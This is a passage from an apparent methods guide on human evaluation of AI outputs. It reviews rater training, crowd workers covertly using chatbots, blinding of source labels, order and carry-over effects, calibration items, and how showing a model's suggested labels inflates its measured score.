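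Training gives raters time to settle on a scale. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said they needed 10 to 20 stories before their scores became steady, whereas most crowd workers rated only one or two. A practice round of about 20 outputs, which the researcher then discards, would be long enough. It would ideally include some very good and some very bad outputs, since the teachers had to readjust their scale when they moved from human stories to GPT-2's.

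A pilot shows where the instructions fail. During their pilot, Freitag and colleagues realised that some translations were too garbled for raters to mark individual errors, so they added a category for them. Beck suggests asking pilot raters to explain every judgement, which would take too long in the full study. The main study can still go wrong after a good pilot. When Karpinska and colleagues ran one task on three days with the same filters and new workers, agreement on grammar (alpha) was 0.21, then −0.03, then 0.18. Running the main study in batches lets researchers notice unreliable ratings before they spend the whole budget.

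Attention checks are planted items with an obvious answer, which catch raters who aren't reading. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) screened its crowd workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing a deliberately easy check. It spent almost £800, and only 24% passed. Two language models passed the same check, so a pass no longer proves that a person read the text.

Researchers can also check working time, but Mechanical Turk's own timer can overstate it. The timer starts when a worker accepts a task, and many workers accept a batch and do the tasks one after another. For one worker, the timer showed an average of 360 seconds per story, while the median gap between submissions was 13 seconds. On average, about 42% of the ratings Karpinska and colleagues collected came from workers whose median gap was under 40 seconds. Researchers should set such a cut-off before they see the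 results, because dropping raters afterwards can change which system wins.

These exclusions offset much of the savings from crowd work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* had to discard 23 of its 41 crowd workers but still paid them, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for the students. For 200 stories, Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 on Mechanical Turk and $187.50 to the teachers.

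Higher pay attracts more raters, but most of the studies Beck reviews found that it didn't improve their work. Very low pay can still do harm, because workers think it more acceptable to rush a badly paid task. Bonuses for good work have had mixed results. They are especially awkward for evaluation, where there is often no answer key and the easiest measure of good work is agreement with other raters. A rater who loses money by disagreeing has a reason to guess what the others will say. A fair fixed rate avoids this. Telling raters what their work is for may also help. In one experiment, workers who believed they were helping medical research produced better labels.

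### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater working at home can paste the text into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's answer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) used keystroke records and a program trained to recognise AI text to estimate that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the rate at around 30%, and at about half that when researchers asked workers not to use AI and made AI harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste.

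Later estimates vary widely. According to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), one laboratory found that up to 45% of submissions contained answers evidently written by AI, some with phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool it used.

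*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often online workers use ChatGPT. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers and matched the times of their chats to 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, and the share hadn't risen in more than three years. Although 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. The figures imply that even this group used it for only about one submission in 20.

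The 1% figure is less reassuring for an evaluation of long AI-written reports than for Prolific studies in general, because it averages over every kind of study, including short questionnaires that nobody needs help with. Rating a long report is tedious, and a chatbot can do it in seconds, so it may be closer to the 2023 summarising task. Asking for scores or multiple-choice answers doesn't prevent this, since about half of the assisted submissions involved them. Sehgal and colleagues also couldn't observe the use of other chatbots, which three-quarters of the workers used at least monthly.

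Even a little copying can spoil a test of a model. In the earlier example, raters who were right 80% of the time agreed with a 60%-accurate model on 56% of comments, and a researcher could work back from that to the 60%. If one rater in five secretly submits the model's own answers, agreement rises to

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.648

The same calculation now gives (0.648 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.75. The model looks 75% accurate because some of the "human" labels are its own. If only 1% of the labels are copies, the estimate is 61%, so the copying hardly matters.

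Raters can bias an evaluation by consulting any chatbot, not only the model under test. A different chatbot may share some of the tested model's mistakes, and relying on it will then make the model look better than it is. The judgements of two raters who ask the same chatbot are also no longer independent, even if the raters have never met.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds had seen AI-written answers. Those 44 most often mentioned an AI-like style and unusually fast completion as signs of AI use. Speed may be a poor clue, because Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Asking people directly didn't work on Prolific, where every participant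 denied using AI, including the 8% who had pasted in suspicious text.

Xu and Malkin had more success recording when participants copied survey questions and pasted in outside text. This works less well for ratings, because a rater can get a score from a chatbot and click it without pasting anything. If raters must explain some of their scores in a sentence or two, the researcher can record whether they paste the explanations and can also read them. Xu and Malkin also asked participants, "What's the shape of a red ball?" Most suspected AI users said "sphere" or "spherical", and most others said "round" or "circle". Plenty of honest people would say "sphere", so the answer can only support other evidence.

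Efforts to prevent AI use have limits too. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none of 50 for suspected use, compared with 4 of 50 without the request, a difference that could be due to chance. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Workers also risk little by using AI. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 submissions in which workers had used AI despite instructions banning it and the researchers had decided whether to pay. The researchers paid for all 60.

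Platforms have better tools against AI agents that complete a whole study by themselves. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an experiment in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of agents passed a video check. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that Prolific's own agent detector was 100% accurate in the company's internal tests. Neither result is strong evidence that platforms can detect a real person with a chatbot open in another window.

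The most promising measure is probably to vet raters over time. A few workers account for most of the AI use, so a researcher who keeps a small panel and reviews its explanations across several studies can drop those who use AI most. For a small, important set of labels, raters can work in a supervised room. Hiring experts doesn't remove the need for these precautions. Nine of the 155 people who completed Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, most of them researchers in language technology, said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

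### When raters influence one another

Suppose five raters check whether a summary is accurate, and each is right 80% of the time. If they vote separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the rating website instead shows each rater the earlier votes, and everyone copies the first, the vote is always unanimous but the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single rater. Real raters won't defer that completely, but any deference makes the majority less accurate while increasing agreement, which makes the labels look more reliable.

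Discussion also makes raters' judgements less independent. A rater who hears a colleague's score and reasons starts from them, and may also go along with them to avoid an argument. The most confident rater may not be the most accurate. In Russell and colleagues' study, the freelancers who could barely tell AI articles from human ones rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for those who were nearly always right.

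Crowd workers may influence one another without the researcher knowing. Beck describes forums where they swap strategies for particular tasks, and notes that several people may share an account. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants and none of the Prolific participants had closely related internet addresses. This suggests that some of the Mechanical Turk participants were working together or were the same person using several accounts.

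Hiding votes and scores until everyone has finished prevents the most obvious way raters influence each other. Researchers can also limit how many ratings one person gives. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiments, a few workers supplied more than half the ratings, so their habits dominated the averages. Freitag and colleagues assigned three of six professional raters to each document, rotating through all 20 possible groups of three. This kept any fixed trio from developing its own standard and let the researchers compare every rater with every other.

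### Settling disagreements

Majority voting works well when there is a right answer and raters make different mistakes. One of the five good human detectors in Russell and colleagues' study caught only 17% of articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none when the model was told to sound human. The five detectors' majority vote still caught 97% and 100% of these articles, respectively, and was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles. On that article, the three detectors who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure didn't find enough of their usual clues. They had never discussed the article, but their similar methods led them to the same error. A panel with varied backgrounds gives some protection against this.

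A vote also loses information. If three raters call a reply helpful and two call it patronising, a result of "helpful" leaves out the two who objected. Averaging keeps more of the disagreement and suits scores on a scale, but it lets a harsh rater pull the result down. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English test, the most lenient professional gave an average of 3.5 penalty points per segment and the harshest gave 6.3, partly because they rated different documents. The gap between the best human translation (3.4) and the worst machine translation (5.9) was smaller. Because each rater scored all ten translations of a document, the harshness affected every system about equally. If each rater had scored only one system, the researchers might have mistaken a rater's strictness for poor translation.

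Discussion is most useful when one rater has noticed something that the others can check. Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers review 60 stories on which they had strongly disagreed. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them disagreed with their own earlier rating because of a simple lapse. Sometimes one teacher had lacked a piece of general knowledge. After discussing the remaining disagreements, they agreed on 80% of the stories. They still disagreed on the rest because one was stricter than the other, and there is no reason to persuade a strict rater to be more lenient.

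For whole conversations, discussion can produce agreement without much accuracy, as it did among Chu and colleagues' outside raters.

Researchers can have the benefit of discussion without losing the separate judgements if they record three stages. Each rater submits a score and a short reason, which the software then locks. Raters whose scores differ widely rate the output again alone, without seeing their first score or anyone else's. Only then do they talk. Here is an invented example, in which three raters score a report's accuracy from 0 to 100:

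| Rater | First score | Second score, alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 85 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Average | 70 | 63 | 50 |

C had found that the report cites a court case that doesn't exist. B noticed this on the second reading, and A looked up the case during the discussion. Since anyone can confirm that the case doesn't exist, 50 is probably a better estimate of the report's accuracy than 70. C had no such reason to go from 45 to 50, and that change looks like a concession to the group.

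As in any revision round, researchers should calculate agreement from the first column. The last column contains one joint judgement, so it counts as one label, not three. Researchers can still use it to test the model if nobody in the discussion had seen the model's answer. For a matter of taste, such as whether the report is a pleasure to read, the average of the first scores is the better result, and researchers can skip the discussion.

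## Hiding the source and controlling the order

Raters who work alone and never see a model's prediction can still take cues from the rest of the screen, such as a label showing who wrote the text or another text beside it. The output they scored just before can also affect their rating.

### Source labels

Researchers measure the effect of a source label by showing people the same text under different labels, some of them false. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Their 556 participants read passages from the English translation beside GPT-4's attempts at the same styles and chose which matched the style better. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct ones and some saw swapped ones. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias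 in the Face of AI*, ran the same three conditions on Mechanical Turk with three other kinds of text. The table shows how often people chose the AI's version, with Haverals and Martin's result in the first row.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Rewriting an encyclopedia introduction | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
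| Summarising a news article | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

The texts are the same in every column, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the labels. That difference is about 14 percentage points for literary style and 32 to 37 for the other tasks. A test of literary style would have shown a tie with correct labels and a narrow win for GPT-4 without labels. The effect may be larger in Zhu and colleagues' study because some Mechanical Turk workers rush, and choosing by label is quick.

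Labels also affect ratings of a single text. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments on creative writing. Disclosing the use of AI lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% across 27,000 participants, according to a university summary, Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. One experiment, described in the study's *Online Appendix*, used prize-winning stories written by people. Labelling them as AI-written lowered their appeal score by 0.39 points, and labelling them as written by a person using AI lowered it by the same amount.

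A label can distort ratings of bad texts more than ratings of good ones. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Comments containing a fallacy averaged 3.35 with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. The human label shrank the gap between sound and flawed comments to about 0.5 points, from about 1.4 with no label. Adding a fixed amount to the ratings of everything labelled AI wouldn't correct this distortion, because its size depends on how good the text is.

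Some recent studies find that author labels have little or no effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a 200-word story by Claude. It averaged 4.72 out of 7 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none, and these differences could be due to chance. But the study is too small to contradict Raj and colleagues. The observed drop of 0.20 points between the human and AI labels has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so it is consistent with a 6.2% drop, which would be 0.29 points. The researchers also excluded the 14% of original participants who couldn't say afterwards who the supposed author was. If that many people missed the label, it may not have made much impression on the rest.

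*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found that labelling relationship advice as AI-generated lowered its ratings at most slightly. Readers rated GPT-4's advice above people's advice under either label. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found that in code review, the author's seniority biased ratings but disclosing the use of AI had no effect, although the sample was large enough to detect the disclosure effect reported in earlier research.

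Since the effect of labels is hard to predict and hiding them takes little effort, it makes sense to hide them by default, along with names, job titles and anything else about the author. Labelling only some of the texts is risky because it can change how raters judge the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research in which items without a warning gained credibility because others had one. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, in which an AI label lowered trust only when readers believed that the set mixed human and AI writing. Where ethics rules allow it, researchers can therefore wait until the end to tell raters that a study includes both kinds of writing.

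### When raters guess the source

Raters may still recognize the source of an unlabeled text by its style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that learned to tell which model had written a text, and was still right more than 90% of the time after the researchers had the texts rephrased or translated. People are usually much worse at identifying a text's source, but the five frequent users of language models in Russell and colleagues' study identified 93% of AI articles.

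A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that raters' own guesses influence them as strongly as the labels influenced Haverals and Martin's participants. If they guess at random, half will believe the correct labels and half the swapped ones, and the AI's text will win

(47.8 + 61.5) / 2 = 54.7%

of the comparisons, close to the 55.3% that the researchers found without labels. If the raters guess right 93% of the time, the figure is

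0.93 × 47.8 + 0.07 × 61.5 = 48.8%

The study would have no labels, but its result would be almost the same as with correct ones.

Readers' guesses about the source are correlated with their ratings. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and, after rating each one, guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, participants were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human", and this held for both AI and human poems. They rated poems they believed to be human higher than poems they believed to be AI, and the difference was about as large as the effect of an explicit label.

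This doesn't prove that the guesses changed the ratings, because people may have decided that a poem they liked must be by a person. Similarly, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that readers tended to assume the more readable text was the human one, even though they preferred the human text in only about 30% of pairs.

Researchers usually check blinding by asking raters, after they have finished all their ratings, to guess each text's source. If raters do no better than chance, their beliefs may have added noise but probably didn't favour either side. If they do better than chance, they may have recognised a system's style, or they may have assumed that people wrote the better texts and happened to be right. Asking raters to explain their guesses helps distinguish these two cases. A rater who mentions bullet points has probably noticed a style, while one who says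 "it moved me" may be inferring the source from the quality.

Researchers can remove some clues to a text's source before raters see it. They can give every text the same formatting and request similar lengths, as Zhu and colleagues did. Haverals and Martin deleted introductory phrases such as "Here is the rewritten version:". If raters are supposed to judge style, rewriting the texts to disguise it would alter what they are judging.

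### Carry-over and position

An ordinary summary may look poor after an excellent one, which is called a contrast effect. After scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, one annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) felt inclined to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they would otherwise have received. The opposite effect, assimilation, happens when a rater anchors on the previous score. In yes/no tasks, a rater may also fall for the gambler's fallacy and feel that a "yes" is due after several "no" answers.

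Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found assimilation in scores for Spanish-to-English translations. Translations that followed a low-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a high-scoring one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all the workers had seen the translations in the same order. When each rater sees a different random order, the carry-over differs between raters and averages out. Mathur and colleagues didn't expect the effect to change the ranking of translation systems much, since each system's outputs were scattered through the order. The scores of individual translations were still biased, which matters to anyone who uses them to check an LLM judge one output at a time.

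Raters' judgments can also change over a session. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) examined labels for 3,000 tweets in batches of 50. Compared with the first tweet in a batch, annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the last one hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. They may have been tired or bored. If one system's outputs always came last, that system would look slightly safer than it was.

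In paired comparisons, some raters favour the text they read first. Suppose system X wins 62% of comparisons when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The fair estimate is the average, 56%, so a researcher who always put X first would overstate its success by 6 points. Randomising the order removes this bias on average. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) used random order for 30 pairs of anonymised responses. With so few pairs, one system can easily come first in 18 or 19, so it is safer to show exactly half the pairs in each order.

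Researchers can measure a rater's preference for a position by showing the rater some pairs twice, once in each order. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), human raters saw 15 pairs in both orders, and the researchers calculated the share in which the order had swayed the choice. The second showing should come well after the first, or raters may remember their answer.

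When raters score outputs one at a time, balanced blocks can do what "half in each order" does for pairs. Here is a layout for three systems (A, B and C), three requests and six raters:

| Rater | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, request 1 | B, request 2 | C, request 3 |
| 2 | B, request 3 | C, request 1 | A, request 2 |
| 3 | C, request 2 | A, request 3 | B, request 1 |
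| 4 | A, request 3 | C, request 2 | B, request 1 |
| 5 | C, request 1 | B, request 3 | A, request 2 |
| 6 | B, request 2 | A, request 1 | C, request 3 |

Each system appears twice in each position and immediately follows each of the other systems twice. Two raters score every output, and nobody sees two answers to the same request. If raters give 6 extra points to the first output they see, each system gains those points in two of its six ratings, so every average rises by 2 points and the differences between systems stay the same. Each rater also scores every system once, so a strict rater lowers all three averages equally. For a larger study, the researcher can repeat the layout with new requests and reshuffle which rater gets which row.

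Nahar and colleagues used a similar idea to balance content. They grouped 48 news articles into six overlapping sets of 32. Each set had a partner with the same articles, but articles with a flawed comment in one set had a sound comment in the other. An article that provoked harsh ratings would therefore count against both kinds of comment.

### Comparison texts and model answers

Showing raters a second text lets them compare the two, which is how Karpinska and colleagues' crowd workers came to notice the faults in GPT-2's stories. But the lower scores they then gave those stories also depended on the human-written story shown beside each one. If the human-written stories had been worse, GPT-2's scores might not have fallen, and might even have risen. Scores for outputs shown in pairs are therefore not comparable with scores for outputs shown alone.

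Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text also affect their ratings. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), AI-written synopses scored 0.257 points higher than human ones when readers didn't know who wrote them, but only 0.107 points higher when they did. When readers believed that AI had written everything, they rated both kinds lower for readability.

Even a text the rater wrote can act as a comparison. Festor and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who wrote their own advice before reading ChatGPT's gave ChatGPT higher ratings for quality and afterwards rated their own advice as less authentic. Asking raters to draft an answer first may keep them from simply adopting the model's view, but it can also shift the scores.

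Raters who see a model answer, or reference, may reward outputs for resembling it. Suppose the reference summary of a council meeting begins with a vote on parking charges. A summary that begins with the closure of a library may look wrong, even if residents care more about the library. Researchers can instead give raters a list of facts that any good summary must contain, which avoids suggesting one right order or wording. If raters need the full reference, they can score the output before seeing the reference and again afterwards, and the researcher can keep both scores.

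Raters need the reference for some questions. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) showed readers a passage by a particular author when asking which of two excerpts better captured that author's style, but left it out when asking which excerpt was better written. Making each question a separate task costs more, but *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites evidence that raters' answers to different questions are then less correlated. Beck and colleagues found in earlier work that putting two questions about a tweet on separate screens instead of one changed how often annotators applied each label by five to seven percentage points.

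The rating scale itself may anchor raters. The translation workers in Mathur and colleagues' data used a slider that started at the midpoint. A slider with no marker until the rater clicks would avoid setting a starting value.

### Calibration items

The first few outputs a rater sees help set their scale. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, by Toker, Sarne and Schler, reports 17 experiments in which 1,640 annotators scored the sentiment of customer reviews on a scale of 1 to 5. Annotators who began with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who began with very negative ones gave higher scores.

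Toker and colleagues then tried to steady annotators' use of the scale by adding three calibration reviews at the start, whose scores they ignored. They measured errors against the average score from a large group of annotators. After subtracting the unavoidable error from rounding to whole numbers, the average error was 0.58 points with no calibration reviews, 0.54 with three random ones and 0.47 with three carefully chosen ones. The carefully chosen reviews helped most at the beginning, reducing the error on the next five reviews from 0.61 to 0.46.

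To choose the reviews, the researchers trained a model to predict from the first three whether an annotator's later errors would be large. The results suggested that the first review shouldn't be extreme, the second should be very negative, the third should be near the middle of the scale, and people should largely agree about the second and third. The model's predictions were right only 61% of the time, so the individual rules have weak support. Used together, the rules still worked well, even outside the food reviews they came from. On hotel reviews, the error fell from 0.21 to 0.16.

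It isn't clear that the same rules would suit legal memos or medical summaries. A cautious version for AI outputs is to take a few examples of varied quality from a system outside the study, have a separate group score them, and show the examples to every rater first. Each rater then sees the real outputs in a different order. Toker and colleagues don't tell annotators the right scores. Doing so would probably bring raters' scores closer together but, as with a qualification test, it is safest for errors that anyone can verify.

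A chosen calibration set is the same for every rater and open to inspection, and it reduced the errors in these experiments. It is arguably still an anchor, and Toker and colleagues more or less accept this, calling their set a "more balanced (or neutral) anchor". But raters have to see some item first, and if the researcher doesn't choose it, it is left to chance.

The objection is stronger when the chosen set is bad. If all the examples are excellent, every rater may become too strict, and averaging more raters won't help because they share the same bias. Comparisons between systems would mostly still hold, since every system's scores would fall by about the same amount, but a claim that 80% of a system's answers were acceptable might not be reliable. To test such a claim, a researcher can prepare two reasonable calibration sets and give each to a random half of the raters. If one half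 calls 80% of the answers acceptable and the other 70%, and the gap is too large to be chance, the researcher should publish both figures.

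## What happens when raters see the model's answer first

Calibration examples can shift how raters use a scale, but raters still have to judge each output themselves. If the screen also shows the model's answer for that output, they can just accept it. Many projects show it on purpose, because correcting a machine's labels looks easier than labelling from scratch. Experiments have measured how much this changes the labels, and the score the model gets from them, by showing the model's answers to some groups of raters and not to others.

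### Suggested labels and the model's score

Schroeder and colleagues had crowd workers label 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers ticked every theme that applied from a list of 20 that local organisations had drawn up. The theme "Employers", for example, was for speakers who mentioned their workplace as a factor in a health decision. In the control group, five people labelled each quote without help. In each of three other groups, five people per quote also saw the themes GPT-4 had picked. One group saw them as a list of suggested tags, another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the last saw the suggested themes already highlighted among the answer options. Workers in all three groups were free to ignore the suggestions.

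The number of annotators is 410 in the preprint and 350 in the abstract in the conference proceedings. The figures here come from the preprint. The experiment had seven groups of about 50 people, or about 350 in total, including those in a repeat with another model and a partial repeat with conversations from Boston. The larger number probably includes replacements and people who took part only in a preliminary test.

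To measure how far people followed GPT-4, the researchers calculated the share of GPT-4's themes for each quote that the annotators had also chosen. If GPT-4 picked "Employers" and "Family & Friends", and at least three of the five annotators ticked only "Employers", the overlap for that quote was 50%.

| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions |
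|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The overlap roughly doubled in all three groups, so telling people that the tags came from AI did little to discourage their use. Highlighting the themes in advance produced the highest rate of unanimous agreement, 38%.

Annotators accepted so many suggestions that GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones. In the repeat, which used Llama 3.1, the model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions. The increase tended to be largest for the themes where people and GPT-4 had disagreed most. For "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. For discussion of the post-pandemic future, its score was already 0.81 and did not change with the suggestions. A developer would most want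 to know about the low-scoring themes, and the assisted labels hid most of the disagreement on them.

The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while unassisted annotators found four, so the suggestions made a rare motive look common. A health department planning a campaign could reasonably have drawn opposite conclusions from the two sets of labels.

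Some of the new labels may have been right. With 20 themes to consider, people overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' characteristics, annotators working in Italian missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, but a language model caught it. Unassisted annotators in New York had only low to medium agreement with each other, so 0.47 may well understate how good GPT-4's labels were. We can't tell by how much, because the experiment had no expert labels to compare with. *WhoSaidIt* showed annotators the model's labels only after they had recorded their own, so the model couldn't influence those first labels.

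### Which system the answer key favours

Correcting a model's labels can also change which of two systems looks better. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* with parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence. For each word, a parser predicts the word it depends on and the relation between the two. In "you need help", for example, "help" depends on "need" and is its object. A parser's score is the percentage of words for which it gets both right.

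The annotators were five students with a background in linguistics, who had trained for two months and then spent five months analysing sentences by learners of English. For each of 360 sentences, the researchers randomly assigned four of the students different jobs. One analysed the sentence from scratch, and a second corrected that analysis. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected that of another parser, RBG. The correctors didn't know whether they were looking at a person's work or a program's. Their corrected analyses became three answer keys for the same sentences.

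| How the students made the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a person's analysis | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Correcting Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Correcting RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers were practically tied on the first key, but each scored three or four points higher than the other on the key made by correcting its own output, so the choice of parser for the first draft effectively decided which one came out ahead. Inattention probably doesn't explain much of this, because correctors couldn't approve a word without deleting a symbol beside it.

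Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher, on average, against its rival's key than against the human one. The two parsers made some of the same mistakes, and correctors missed some of these whichever parser had made the draft. Using a competitor's model to suggest labels is therefore only a partial remedy, and this is probably true of language models too. In the New York experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, well above either model's score against labels from unassisted people. Using GPT-4's suggestions as corrected by people would probably have inflated Llama's score too, although Schroeder and colleagues don't report that comparison.

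Berzak and colleagues found that the corrected keys were less accurate than the human-made key. An influential experiment from 1993 had found that people tag parts of speech faster and more accurately when they correct a program's output, and many later projects adopted the method. For each sentence, the fifth student, who had not worked on it, ranked the versions wherever they differed, without knowing where each came from. These judges preferred the human-made key in 62–64% of its disagreements with the Turbo key, and in 57–61% of those with the RBG key. The judges had attended the same weekly meetings as the annotators, so they may have shared some habits with whoever wrote the first analysis.

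The quality problem came mostly from errors that only one parser made. When a corrector had approved something that only one parser proposed, the judges preferred the human version 74–85% of the time, compared with 52–58% when both parsers had proposed it. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the words on which several parsers agree and analyse the rest from scratch. That seems a good way to make training data cheaply, but it is a worse way to make a test, because people would only review the words on which the parsers agree, and those include the parsers' shared mistakes.

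### Experts, and the time suggestions save

Subject experts anchor on suggestions too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four specialists in international policy to analyse interviews about AI policy in India, starting by listing the topics covered. Two worked without help, found 14 and 21 topics, and merged them into a list of 27. The other two saw a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, and their merged list had 12. They mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own.

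All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it took up only a small part of the interviews. Someone working from a ready-made list could easily overlook a topic that isn't on it, but with two people on each side, the gap between 27 topics and 12 could also be a matter of personal style.

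The second part of the study is better evidence because each of the four experts worked both with and without GPT-4's suggestions. They assigned topics from the final list to the paragraphs of one interview without help, and to those of another with GPT-4's choices on the screen. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and was higher with suggestions for every expert. GPT-4's precision, the share of its labels that the expert also gave, was 44% without suggestions and 71% with them.

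The experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96, excluding one of the four experts, who was interrupted. Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers saved no time. They averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66–79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. The assisted groups had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful, so these times don't show that suggestions slow people down. The studies may differ because of text length. A short quote takes little time to read with or without help, while suggestions might let someone skim an hour-long interview.

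The crowd workers felt more confident with suggestions and said they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding. Raters' reports that the suggestions helped are therefore weak evidence that their labels improved.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found little sign of anchoring in a small test. Two annotators checked a language model's emotion labels for 40 short texts, and their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. When they worked without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The team went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts. Anchoring may have been weak in this task, but two people and 40 texts are too few to establish that.

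### Approving wrong answers and rejecting right ones

A rater who reviews pre-annotations can undercorrect by approving a wrong one or overcorrect by rejecting a right one. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong pre-annotations that the rater approves, and the overcorrection rate is the share of right ones that the rater rejects.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues measured both rates for 2,784 crowd workers who checked greenhouse gas figures in company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was right. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, including those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without an AI, to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, for which four statements were wrong and three were right.

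Suppose a worker approves two of the four wrong statements and rejects one of the three right ones. Undercorrection is 50%, overcorrection is 33%, and the worker has judged four of the seven statements correctly, or 57%. A worker who rejects everything without reading also gets 57%, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish workers who read but make mistakes from those who don't read.

Half the workers only had to say that a statement was wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type the value made fewer corrections, approving more wrong statements but also rejecting fewer right ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but there was no difference in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics. Some workers presumably approved a statement to avoid the typing. Others may have looked for the correct value and found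 that the AI's was right.

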